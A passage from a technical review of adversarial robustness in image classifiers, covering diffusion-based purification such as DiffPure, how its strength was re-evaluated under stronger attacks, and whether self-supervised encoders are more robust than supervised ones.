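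The robustness of such methods is hard to determine. According to *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022), computing gradients through the whole purifier took too much memory, so earlier work either used gradient-free attacks or approximated the gradients. The usual approximation, BPDA, runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged.

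Other early purifiers searched a generative model's possible outputs for an image that resembled the attacked one. Their success depended heavily on the model. Nie and colleagues compared several models using a classifier that detects glasses in photographs of faces. At a budget of 16/255, robust accuracy was 0% with a variational autoencoder, 75.00% with the best generative adversarial network and 90.63% with a diffusion model.

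### How a diffusion model restores an image

A diffusion model learns by removing noise that the training program has added. For a clean image x₀ and a noise level t, the program computes

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The number ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises, usually over 1,000 steps, so the picture gradually fades into noise. A network ε_θ receives the noisy image and the noise level, and learns to predict the noise:

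$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,\,t}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$$

This is a self-supervised task, since the correct answer is the noise that the program drew.

To restore an image, the model works backwards one step at a time:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t$$

Here α_t is ᾱ_t divided by ᾱ_{t−1}, z_t is fresh random noise, and σ_t sets its strength. Each step subtracts a little of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of new noise. If the process starts from pure noise, it produces a new image.

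The predicted noise also shows where more natural images lie. The score is the direction in which the probability density of noisy images rises fastest, and it is approximately the predicted noise with its sign reversed:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

### DiffPure

Nie and colleagues turned this into a defence called DiffPure. It needs only an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier:

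1. Add noise to the incoming image with the first equation, up to a chosen level t*.
2. Run the reverse steps from t* back to zero.
3. Classify the result.

(They write both processes as differential equations in continuous time, but the step-by-step version behaves almost identically.)

On CIFAR-10, noising stops a tenth of the way through the full process, where ᾱ is about 0.90. The image then keeps 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, five times the attacker's budget of eight.

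The choice of t* is a trade-off between removing the perturbation and preserving the object, since more noise destroys more of both. Raising t* from 7.5% to 10% of the full process lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised robust accuracy under BPDA from 77.43% to 81.40%. With still more noise, robust accuracy falls too, because the model starts restoring a different object. Pei and colleagues try to reduce this trade-off by adding strong noise where the classifier's activations are strongest and weak noise elsewhere. However, the classifier computes those activations from the attacked image, so an attacker may be able to influence where the noise goes.

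With a standard classifier on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's reported robust accuracy was 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra real data. The advantage was much larger for attacks not used in adversarial training. One network trained against per-pixel changes had 49.0% robust accuracy against them, compared with 70.0% for DiffPure with the same architecture. The figures were 19.2% and 70.9% when the attack limited the total change, and 4.8% and 55.0% when it shifted pixels to new positions. This advantage against unfamiliar attacks is the main attraction of purification, since the diffusion model isn't trained on any attack.

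### What DiffPure's theorems guarantee

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noising to level t, and q_t that of attacked images. The first theorem states that

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) \le 0$$

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. Adding noise therefore always brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, until they match.

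This is true, but it holds for any two distributions of images, so noise also brings images of horses closer to images of deer. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) therefore note in *NADD* that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a restored image will belong to its original class.

The theorem also does not establish how close the distributions are at the noise level DiffPure uses. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *ADBM* that they often remain noticeably different, and a rough calculation for a single image supports this. A typical PGD perturbation on CIFAR-10 has a length of about 1.08 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. DiffPure shrinks this to 1.02 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.16 in every direction. The noisy versions of the clean and attacked images are then centred more than six standard deviations apart. Someone who knew the perturbation could tell them apart almost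 every time, so the noise has not hidden the attack.

Li and colleagues train the diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images directly into clean ones. This improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.4 points on average, but it makes the method more dependent on particular attacks than DiffPure is.

The second theorem limits the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. With high probability,

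$$\|\hat x - x\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_1 + \gamma\, C_2$$

Here δ is the attacker's perturbation and γ grows with the amount of noise. C₁ depends on the number of pixel values and the required confidence level, and C₂ on the largest score the model can produce.

The last two terms vanish when there is no noise and grow as noise increases, so the bound is smallest without purification. It limits the damage that purification can do, but does not guarantee that the purified image will be closer to the original than the attacked one was. *LoRID* (2024) adds a lower bound on the error and shows that looping through the early, low-noise steps can reduce the error compared with one longer pass.

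### The dispute over DiffPure's strength

An attacker who knows the defence needs the gradient through the purifier and the classifier together. DiffPure runs its network about 100 times per CIFAR-10 image, and ordinary backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of every run. Nie and colleagues avoided this storage with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy is limited by the numerical solver.

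The attacker must also deal with randomness. DiffPure draws new noise every time it runs, so the same image has a different gradient each time. The standard remedy is to average over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). If P_ξ is the purifier with random draws ξ, and f is the classifier, the attacker uses

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L\big(f(P_{\xi_k}(x)),\, y\big)$$

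Suppose a pixel's gradients in three draws are +3, −1 and +1. The average is +1, so the attack brightens the pixel, even though this lowers the loss for the second draw.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, kept the averaging but replaced the adjoint method with direct backpropagation through a shortened purifier, which removes the same total noise in fewer steps. Under PGD with 200 attack steps and 20 draws per step, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.84%, compared with 74.38% under PGD with the adjoint method. Poor gradients therefore account for most of the difference from the original figure.

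Measured robustness also depended on the attack. With the improved gradients, accuracy was still 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD. AutoAttack is usually the stronger attack, but that ranking comes from models without random components.

Li and colleagues then computed exact gradients by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. They measured 45.83%, and doubling either the number of draws or the number of attack steps made no real difference. They compare this result with 51.13%, Lee and Kim's figure for a larger classifier. On that comparison, exact gradients removed another five points, so the two re-evaluations agree less closely than they seem to.

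Other purifiers fared worse. One guides the reverse process to stay near the input image, and its robust accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under Lee and Kim's attack. Accuracy was 6.88% with a stronger form of guidance and 38.44% with none. Guidance apparently preserves the attack by keeping the output close to the attacked image.

Lee and Kim also found that purification can weaken a classifier that is already robust. One adversarially trained network had 69.03% robust accuracy alone and 58.24% with a diffusion purifier in front of it. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination improves robustness, but their test used the adjoint method. Lee and Kim's own purifier, which repeats the process eight times with increasing noise, reached 55.82% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 66% under PGD for adversarially trained networks of the same architecture.

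### Should the attacker know the random draws?

In all the evaluations so far, the attacker did not know the purifier's random draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) fixed the draws and revealed them to the attacker. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell to 16.8%, as reported in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025). Liu and Wei's own version of the test brought it down to 23.7%.

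| Evaluation | Attack | Draws known | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | No | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, shortened purifier | No | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD, exact gradients | No | 45.83% |
| Liu and Wei | PGD, fixed draws | Yes | 23.7% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | Fixed draws | Yes | 16.8% |

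The argument for keeping the noise secret is that a real purifier can draw it after the image arrives, so no attacker could know it in advance. Nie and colleagues treat this randomness as a legitimate part of the defence. When they replaced the random reverse steps with deterministic ones, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. They concluded that the defence needs randomness and suggested adding more by varying t* at random.

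The draws should arguably be revealed because keeping them secret may only hide weaknesses from current attacks. An averaged gradient targets the average of many purifiers, but the attacked image passes through only one. Liu and Wei therefore describe averaging as a transfer attack, one designed on one system and used on another. They found that perturbations computed for two different sets of draws had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging raised the correlation with the best attack for a particular set of draws to only 0.17. Much of the apparent robustness could therefore be gradient masking, which a better attack would remove.

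Relying on secrecy also has a practical problem. An attacker who can submit an image repeatedly gets new random draws each time and may need the cleaning to fail only once.

More recent measurements further weaken the case for secrecy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 ImageNet-style images that every system in the comparison classified correctly. At 4/255, an ordinary attack on the classifier alone fooled the DiffPure system on 6.0% of them. An attack computed through a simplified purifier with three denoising steps fooled it on 63.6%, without access to DiffPure's gradients or random draws.

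Someone who runs a purifier with secret draws will care about accuracy under the strongest attack possible without knowing them. Tests in which the attacker knows the draws are better for judging whether a learned model of natural images makes a classifier robust, because they exclude robustness that comes only from unpredictable noise.

### Purified images move away from the originals

Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean originals. This is evidence against the simplest explanation for whatever robustness remains, which is that the purifier roughly restores the original image. The average distance to the clean image rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to any one pixel value rose from eight brightness levels to about 80. A standard measure of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

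Distances also rose with deterministic reverse steps, with other attacks, on ImageNet, and when the perturbation was random noise. These results rule out the literal version of the denoising view, in which the purifier subtracts the perturbation and leaves the original picture.

A weaker version is that purified images are more natural as a group, even if each one differs from its original. Liu and Wei found some support for this, since purification brought attacked images closer to clean ones by a common measure of the difference between two sets of images. But across purifiers and noise levels, a smaller difference did not reliably go with higher robust accuracy, which is a problem for the explanation based on DiffPure's first theorem.

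### Compression of the image space

Liu and Wei propose a different explanation, which can be seen only when the random draws are fixed, so that the purifier always gives the same output for the same input. They made many copies of a clean image, each with a small random change, and purified them all. The radius of the group grew from 1.00 to 3.28 when each copy had new draws, but shrank to 0.24 when every copy had the same draws.

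With fixed draws, neighbouring images move a long way together and end up near the purified version of the clean image, which Liu and Wei call the anchor point. If the classifier labels the anchor point correctly, this smaller group is less likely to cross a class boundary than the original group was. This explains how an attacked image can move farther from the clean image and still become easier to classify.

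The compression rate measures the effect for a perturbation η:

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|P_\xi(x+\eta) - P_\xi(x)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

DiffPure's average rate on CIFAR-10 is 0.231, so a perturbation of eight brightness levels affects the classifier roughly as much as one of 8 × 0.231 = 1.8 levels. This weakens the attack, but the classifier is still fragile.

This gives a testable prediction. Liu and Wei measured the smallest perturbation that fools the unprotected classifier at each anchor point. They used the distribution of these perturbations and the average compression rate to predict robust accuracy without attacking the purifier. The table compares three versions of the purifier at the same noise level, with the random draws fixed and known.

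| Version | Clean accuracy | Compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse steps only, no noise added first | 87.2% | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Standard DiffPure | 85.5% | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Deterministic reverse steps | 87.5% | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions put the three versions in the right order and are fairly close. The largest error is for the first version, where the prediction is six points too high. One likely reason is that Liu and Wei measured compression with random perturbations, while an attacker looks for directions that the purifier compresses less. They also made predictions for ImageNet but left testing them to later work.

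In the first row, omitting the noising step increased robust accuracy by 11 points and slightly improved clean accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with DiffPure's original rationale, because if robustness came from masking the perturbation with noise, omitting the noise should have reduced it.

### Two sources of apparent robustness

Liu and Wei combine these findings by splitting measured robustness into two parts:

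$$\text{measured robustness} = \text{robustness with fixed, known draws} + \text{effect of unknown draws}$$

The equation always holds because they define the second part as whatever is left over. Their substantive claim is that compression accounts for the first part and the attacker's poor aim for the second.

For the second part, they model the directions that fool a classifier as a cap on a sphere, centred on the best attack direction. The model predicts that accuracy should fall abruptly as a perturbation turns from a random direction towards the best one, and on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images it mostly did. The model also predicts that unknown draws should have less effect as the attacker's direction approaches the best one. Their measurements agree, but every attack made without knowledge of the draws had a correlation below about 0.2 with the best attack, and they have no measurements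 between that and a perfect match.

The relative size of the two parts depends on the attack. Liu and Wei measured 71.9% robust accuracy with plain PGD and unknown draws, and 23.7% with known draws, so two-thirds of the robustness seems to come from randomness. With averaging, their figure for unknown draws was 59.3%. Li and colleagues' stronger attack left only 45.83%, which would make the two parts about equal. (That comparison is rough, because the implementations differ.)

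On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, fixing the random draws reduced robust accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. The attack used BPDA, which only approximates the gradient, so an attack using the exact gradient might have reduced accuracy further.

### Why a diffusion model compresses images

The compression comes from the score, which points from each image towards more probable ones. Where these directions converge, the score has negative divergence, and two nearby images that follow them move closer together.

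A simple case shows how this works. Suppose natural images followed a normal distribution with variance σᵢ² along direction i. A small step of size h along the score multiplies the difference between two images in that direction by

$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma_i^2}$$

With h = 0.001, 90% of the difference in a direction with variance 0.01 remains after each step, and 12% remains after 20 steps. In a direction with variance 1, 98% remains after 20 steps. The process therefore removes differences in directions where natural images hardly vary and preserves them where images vary a lot.

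Liu and Wei derive a similar result for the reverse steps of a real diffusion model, where d is the number of pixel values:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CR}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(1 - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{d\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\nabla\cdot\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)$$

The noise prediction points away from probable images, so its divergence ∇·ε_θ is positive where the score converges. The larger this divergence is, the more the reverse step compresses. The noising stage shrinks differences by at most about 10%, so nearly all the compression happens in the reverse steps.

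This gives the learned model of natural images a role, though not the one intended in DiffPure. The model has learned the directions in which natural images vary, and it suppresses changes in other directions. But it won't necessarily suppress a perturbation that turns one natural-looking image into another. Compression is also not enough by itself, because a purifier that returned the same picture for every input would compress perfectly but be useless.

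### Purifiers in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion purifiers are slow, and several recent designs try to fix this. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, smooth away fine detail with a filter, then use a diffusion model trained for super-resolution to put plausible detail back. They report an average 44-fold speed-up over existing diffusion defences. They also found that about 38% of AutoAttack's adversarial examples on ImageNet failed once their pixel values were converted to whole numbers. Those examples were easy to disrupt, so removing them is little evidence that the purifier would withstand an attack designed with it in mind.

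NADD, from January 2026, uses much more noise than DiffPure in both directions. To keep the picture recognisable, it corrects the image during the reverse steps so that the result lies in a ring around the original, neither too close nor too far. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the region immediately around an attacked image contains too many points of the wrong class. This fits Liu and Wei's finding that purification doesn't work by returning images to their starting point.

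NADD takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on one H100 graphics card, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for Lee and Kim's eight-round purifier. NADD needs fewer than 38 steps, which also makes it practical to compute full gradients when testing it.

Its robust accuracy on ImageNet is 44.23% under AutoAttack at 4/255, which Nguyen and colleagues present as a record for both purification and adversarial training. That claim is too strong unless it is limited to certain classifiers, because DiffPure's original paper reports 44.39% with a larger convolutional network, and the adversarially fine-tuned vision transformer with MIMIR pre-training reached 54.28%.

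AutoAttack may also overstate robustness here, as it did for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The gap looks smaller on ImageNet, where DiffPure's original 40.93% under AutoAttack fell only to 38.71% in Lee and Kim's PGD test. Still, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that extra noise helps by deceiving attacks that rely on the diffusion model's estimates, which resembles the second of Liu and Wei's two sources, though they say that NADD does not depend on obscured gradients. A test with fixed, known draws would show how much of the 44.23% comes from compression.

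In July 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that purifiers seldom reverse a perturbation. They added five patterns of random noise to each image at 16/255, averaged ten runs of the purifier for each pattern, and checked how each pixel value in the output changed. The output stayed within two brightness levels of the result for the clean image at relatively few locations. More often, it shifted in the same direction whether the noise had brightened or darkened that pixel. They interpret this as the purifier smoothing or redirecting the perturbation instead of undoing it.

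The finding agrees with Liu and Wei's distances but is weaker evidence, because it comes from random noise rather than attacks. Part of the finding may also be a sampling effect, because the result for the clean image is an average of only ten random runs. An error in that average would make all five responses appear to shift the same way.

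## Is a self-supervised model more robust before any adversarial training?

Most of the methods so far get their robustness from attacked training images, added noise or a separate purifier. The views based on richer features and invariance suggest that an encoder trained on a pretext task should be harder to fool than a supervised one, even without adversarial training. Two large studies tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

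Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, measured 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for both a supervised and a contrastive network under attacks with a budget of 8/255. The dispute over which kind of network is more robust is therefore about much weaker attacks, mostly with budgets of 1/255 or 0.25/255.

### Alignment and uniformity

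The case against self-supervision starts from the way contrastive learning arranges images. Contrastive methods usually scale every feature vector to length 1, so all images lie on the surface of a sphere with many dimensions. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, measure alignment (how close together two views of one image lie) and uniformity (how evenly the images as a whole spread over the sphere) with the losses

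$$L_{\mathrm{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^{\alpha}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}$$

Here x and x⁺ are two views of one image, x and y are two images drawn independently, and α and t are positive constants. Lower values mean better alignment and uniformity.

Wang and Isola proved that the InfoNCE loss rewards both properties. As the number of negatives M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

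$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{y}\, e^{f(x)\cdot f(y)/\tau}$$

Perfect alignment minimizes the first term, and perfect uniformity minimizes the second, where it is possible. An encoder trained on a finite set of images can't achieve both, because perfect alignment maps all views of an image to a single point, which leaves gaps between the points.

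Wang and Isola consider uniformity desirable because it preserves information about the images, and they found that both measures agree well with performance on later tasks. But those tasks used clean images, and an arrangement that gives good clean accuracy could still leave many images close to a class boundary.

### Why uniformity could make a classifier fragile

The contrastive loss treats every other image as a negative, so it pushes images of horses away from each other as well as from images of trucks. Gupta and colleagues call a pair of images from the same class a false negative. They argue that false negatives spread each class out and leave the classes poorly separated, so a small perturbation can carry an image across a boundary.

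Suppose an encoder places two pictures of horses and two of trucks on a circle of radius 1. If both horses are at 0° and both trucks at 180°, the classes are as far apart as possible, and the uniformity loss, computed over the six pairs with t = 2, is −1.10. Spreading the pictures evenly, with the horses at 0° and 90° and the trucks at 180° and 270°, lowers the loss to −4.40. The average distance between pictures of different classes is now only 1.21 times the distance between pictures of the same class, and every picture is next to one from the other class.

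Gupta and colleagues measured this ratio on CIFAR-10 and found it was 1.19 for self-supervised contrastive learning and 1.98 for supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to pull images of the same class together and push apart only images from different classes.

The last step, that poor class separation makes a model fragile, is the weak one, and they support it only with an intuitive argument. Robustness also depends on how far a perturbation moves the features. If one encoder puts its classes twice as far apart as another, but the same attack moves its features three times as far, the first encoder is easier to fool.

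### The evidence against self-supervision

Their best experiment trained ResNet-50 networks for 1,000 epochs each, using the same augmentations except for weaker colour changes in ordinary supervised training. The results are averages over five runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, one-step attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 1/255 | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
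| Ordinary supervised | 95.4% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 13.6% |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 38.8% | 24.3% | 11.9% |
| Self-supervised contrastive | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.7% | 8.7% |
| Self-supervised, fewer false negatives | 93.5% | 33.6% | 19.3% | – |

The self-supervised network did worst in every comparison between the first three rows. The pattern was even clearer for video. On UCF101, a dataset of human action clips, one contrastive network had higher clean accuracy than a supervised one (75.5% against 59.4%), but its accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 was only 4.0%, compared with 12.6% for the supervised network.

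The method in the last row of the table is a test of the explanation, because it stops treating two images as negatives once their features are similar enough. It starts with a strict similarity threshold and relaxes it as the features improve. This closed about half the gap with supervised contrastive learning under AutoAttack. Higher clean accuracy is unlikely to explain the improvement, because an earlier way of removing false negatives raised clean accuracy further, to 95.1%, but raised robust accuracy only to 15.1%.

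That comparison also counts somewhat against the explanation, since both methods remove false negatives and only one helped much. The CIFAR-100 result is another problem for the explanation, because supervised contrastive learning is designed to make tight clusters but was less robust there than ordinary supervised training.

The number of false negatives doesn't fit this explanation very well either. With equally common classes, about one negative in ten is false on CIFAR-10, but only one in a thousand on ImageNet. If false negatives were the main cause, the disadvantage should mostly disappear on ImageNet. But SimCLR had 4.4% robust accuracy there under AutoAttack at 0.25/255, compared with 16.2% for a supervised network. Uniformity could still be harmful when false negatives are rare, but then removing them would not help much.

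### The evidence for self-supervision

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares seven self-supervised ResNet-50 models with one supervised ResNet-50. SimCLR and MoCo v3 use negatives. DINO and BYOL learn without negatives, each from a slowly updated copy of itself. SwAV matches views through cluster assignments, and Barlow Twins and VICReg avoid collapse by making the features carry different information.

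Çağatan and colleagues averaged accuracy over 34 attacks. Eighteen compute a new perturbation for each image, and 16 use one universal pattern. The table gives their ImageNet results, with separate averages for the two kinds of attack.

| Model | Clean | All attacks | Relative loss | Per-image attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 46% | 34.0% | 47.8% |
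| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% | 48% | 32.9% | 45.8% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 37.0% | 48% | 33.1% | 41.3% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 36.5% | 49% | 33.1% | 40.2% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 55% | 31.4% | 38.0% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% | 55% | 27.3% | 41.9% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% | 57% | 27.9% | 37.8% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 32.1% | 53% | 26.6% | 38.3% |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised models are generally more robust, but the table only partly supports this. Four of the seven self-supervised models did better than the supervised model, while DINO, SwAV and SimCLR did worse in absolute terms. DINO trailed by a negligible amount on the overall average but by about four points under per-image attacks.

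The results still count against the idea that negative pairs cause fragility. MoCo v3, which uses them, did best, while DINO, which doesn't, had the largest relative loss under per-image attacks. Çağatan and colleagues also measured distances between and within classes on CIFAR-10, but these did not explain the differences in robustness.

#### What changed between versions of MoCo

All three versions of MoCo use a contrastive loss, but their average accuracy under attack rose from 17.4% in v1 to 32.4% in v2 and 40.5% in v3. Çağatan and colleagues attribute the first increase mainly to a small nonlinear network that v2 places between the encoder and the loss. They attribute the second to larger batches and an extra network that predicts one view's features from the other's.

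Clean accuracy also rose, from 60.6% to 74.6%, so some of the improvement may come from better features in general. Comparing MoCo v3 with MoCo v2 partly controls for this. After 100 epochs, MoCo v3 had clean accuracy close to MoCo v2's (68.9% vs. 67.7%), but higher accuracy under per-image attacks (30.7% vs. 24.6%). The design around the contrastive loss therefore seems to matter, although this comparison can't isolate the effect of any one change.

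#### The advantage on other tasks

Çağatan and colleagues froze the encoders and trained linear classifiers on nine other datasets. On average, all seven self-supervised models beat the supervised one. MoCo v3 had 40.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 31.2% for the supervised model. Its clean accuracy was also higher (80.5% versus 74.6%), so the self-supervised features suited these datasets better even without attacks.

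The advantage narrowed considerably after full fine-tuning. Under linear probing, the models most weakened by per-image attacks on ImageNet also tended to be the most weakened on the other datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.79. After fine-tuning, that correlation fell to 0.12, but the correlation for universal attacks was still 0.88. Fine-tuning therefore seems to change weaknesses to per-image attacks much more than weaknesses to universal attacks.

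Self-supervision also helped less in segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and detection, which draws boxes around objects. With frozen encoders, every model lost between 73% and 78% of its segmentation score on Pascal VOC, a standard photo dataset. In detecting people, the supervised model scored 18.0 under attack, near the middle of a range from 13.1 to 22.0. The supervised model came last on COCO, a larger detection dataset, but only half a point behind SimCLR.

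### How much do the two studies disagree?

The results of Çağatan and colleagues mostly agree with those of Gupta and colleagues on the models both studies tested, although Çağatan and colleagues present the two sets of findings as contradictory. The table compares ResNet-50 results on ImageNet at 0.25/255. Both studies ran PGD for 40 steps.

| Model | One step, Gupta and colleagues | One step, Çağatan and colleagues | PGD, Gupta and colleagues | PGD, Çağatan and colleagues |
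|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 39.4% | 39.4% | 32.6% | 39.8% |
| Supervised | 38.2% | 38.8% | 28.2% | 35.4% |
| SimCLR | 24.3% | 24.3% | 10.9% | 26.8% |
| SwAV | 23.4% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 26.7% |

In both studies, BYOL is slightly more robust than the supervised network, and SimCLR and SwAV are clearly less robust. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from their choice of models. Gupta and colleagues tested MoCo v3 only as a vision transformer, where it had 27.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.25/255, compared with 47.0% for a supervised transformer. Çağatan and colleagues found that MoCo v3 did better as a ResNet-50 and DINO as a transformer, but they had no supervised transformer for comparison.

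The perturbation budget can also reverse a result. In the same transformer comparison, DINO beat the supervised model under AutoAttack at 0.25/255, scoring 51.5%, but under PGD at 1/255 it scored 14.1% and the supervised model scored 27.5%.

#### Weak attacks favour the self-supervised models

The PGD columns also suggest that Çağatan and colleagues' attack was too weak. For all three self-supervised models, but not the supervised one, 40 steps of PGD reduced accuracy less than a single step did, perhaps because the steps were too large for such a small budget. Accuracy under Gupta and colleagues' PGD was about seven points lower for the supervised model and 16 points lower for SimCLR. A weak attack therefore overstates SimCLR's robustness relative to the supervised model's.

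Something similar happened on CIFAR-10, where a one-step attack on MoCo v3 with a linear classifier left 33.0% accuracy at 0.25/255 but 52.5% at 1/255. An attacker with the larger budget could use the smaller perturbation, so the 52.5% figure greatly overstates robustness. The supervised model's accuracy fell from 42.8% to 29.7%, as expected. MoCo v3 averages 32.9% over the per-image attacks, compared with 31.7% for the supervised model, but the supervised model would be slightly ahead without the failed one-step attack at 1/255.

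Averaging many attacks makes such problems hard to see. On ImageNet, an attack that changes a single pixel left the supervised model at 73.3% accuracy, while another attack reduced all eight models to 0%. Neither result helps much in comparing the models' robustness, but each counts as much as PGD in the average. AutoAttack avoids this problem by using the worst result for each image instead of an average.

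More than three-quarters of MoCo v3's six-point lead over the supervised model on ImageNet comes from its results under universal attacks. That may be an advantage against an attacker who must use one pattern for many images. But an attacker can do more damage by fitting the perturbation to each image, and under PGD at 1/255 no model had more than 1.5% accuracy.

#### Relative and absolute loss

The two studies emphasize relative loss, the share of clean accuracy that an attack removes. This allows comparison of models with different clean accuracy, but lower clean accuracy can itself make a model's relative loss look better. Suppose two models classify the same 35 of 100 images correctly under attack. If one gets 76 right without an attack and the other gets 69, their relative losses are 54% and 49%. The second looks more robust only because it misclassified seven more images without an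 attack, and those may have been the ones closest to a class boundary.

A model can lose a smaller share of its accuracy under attack than another model and still be less accurate. In Çağatan and colleagues' results, SimCLR lost 53% of its accuracy and the supervised model lost 55%, but SimCLR was less accurate both before and after the attacks.

### Stable features and a fragile classifier

Mehlman and Narayanan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features*, found that contrastive features were more resistant to adversarial perturbations than supervised ones. A classifier built on these features may still not be robust, because a linear layer can turn a small change in the features into a large change in the class scores.

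Çağatan and colleagues measured this amplification on ImageNet by dividing the average change in the scores by the average change in the features. The ratio was 3.0 for the supervised model and between 7.7 and 17.4 for the self-supervised ones. These numbers depend on the scale of the features, so a high ratio doesn't by itself prove that a model is fragile. MoCo v3, the most robust model on average in their tests, had a ratio of 10.9. But because the ratio varies so much between models, a test of feature stability alone can't settle whether self-supervision helps.

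### Masked autoencoders and DINOv2

Plain masked autoencoders and DINOv2 have no consistent advantage. In tests by Çağatan and colleagues, their robustness was neither consistently high nor consistently low. Both fail badly at ordinary perturbation budgets. For example, one masked autoencoder had 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack after clean fine-tuning.

*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) attacked a small DINOv2 transformer with 50-step PGD at 3/255. The attacker had full access to the frozen encoder and the layers added for each task.

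| Task | Measure | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Accuracy | 94.89% | 0.00% |
| Segmentation | Overlap with the correct regions | 79.26% | 10.50% |
| Depth estimation | Error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 6.41 |
| Image retrieval | Mean average precision | 84.46% | 0.46% |

The retrieval attack didn't need labels because it only pushed the features away from those of the clean image. DINOv2 uses a newer method and far more pre-training images than the ImageNet models above, but these were evidently not enough to make its features stable.

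### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

A fair test of the pretext task would use the same architecture, training images, augmentations and number of epochs for every model. Gupta and colleagues' CIFAR experiment comes closest, but it includes only one self-supervised method. The test should also train the same kind of classifier on every frozen encoder, including the supervised one. Parmar's *Adversarial and Natural Corruption Robustness of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* uses the same linear-probing setup for two sizes of DINOv2 and a large MoCo v3, which controls for the classifier but not for the pre-training data.

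The attack should be equally strong against every model, with step sizes that suit the budget. Researchers could measure the smallest perturbation that fools each model, instead of choosing one budget, and use only images that all the models classify correctly. This would avoid the zeros at 8/255 and the choice between relative and absolute loss. Several training runs would show whether differences of two or three points are more than chance.

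The uniformity explanation needs one more experiment. Researchers could use the true labels to remove every false negative from SimCLR without pulling images of the same class together, then measure class separation and feature movement separately. If robustness improved because the classes moved apart, while attacks still moved the features as far as before, Gupta and colleagues would have much better evidence for their explanation.

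## Does the robustness come from pre-training or from adversarial fine-tuning?

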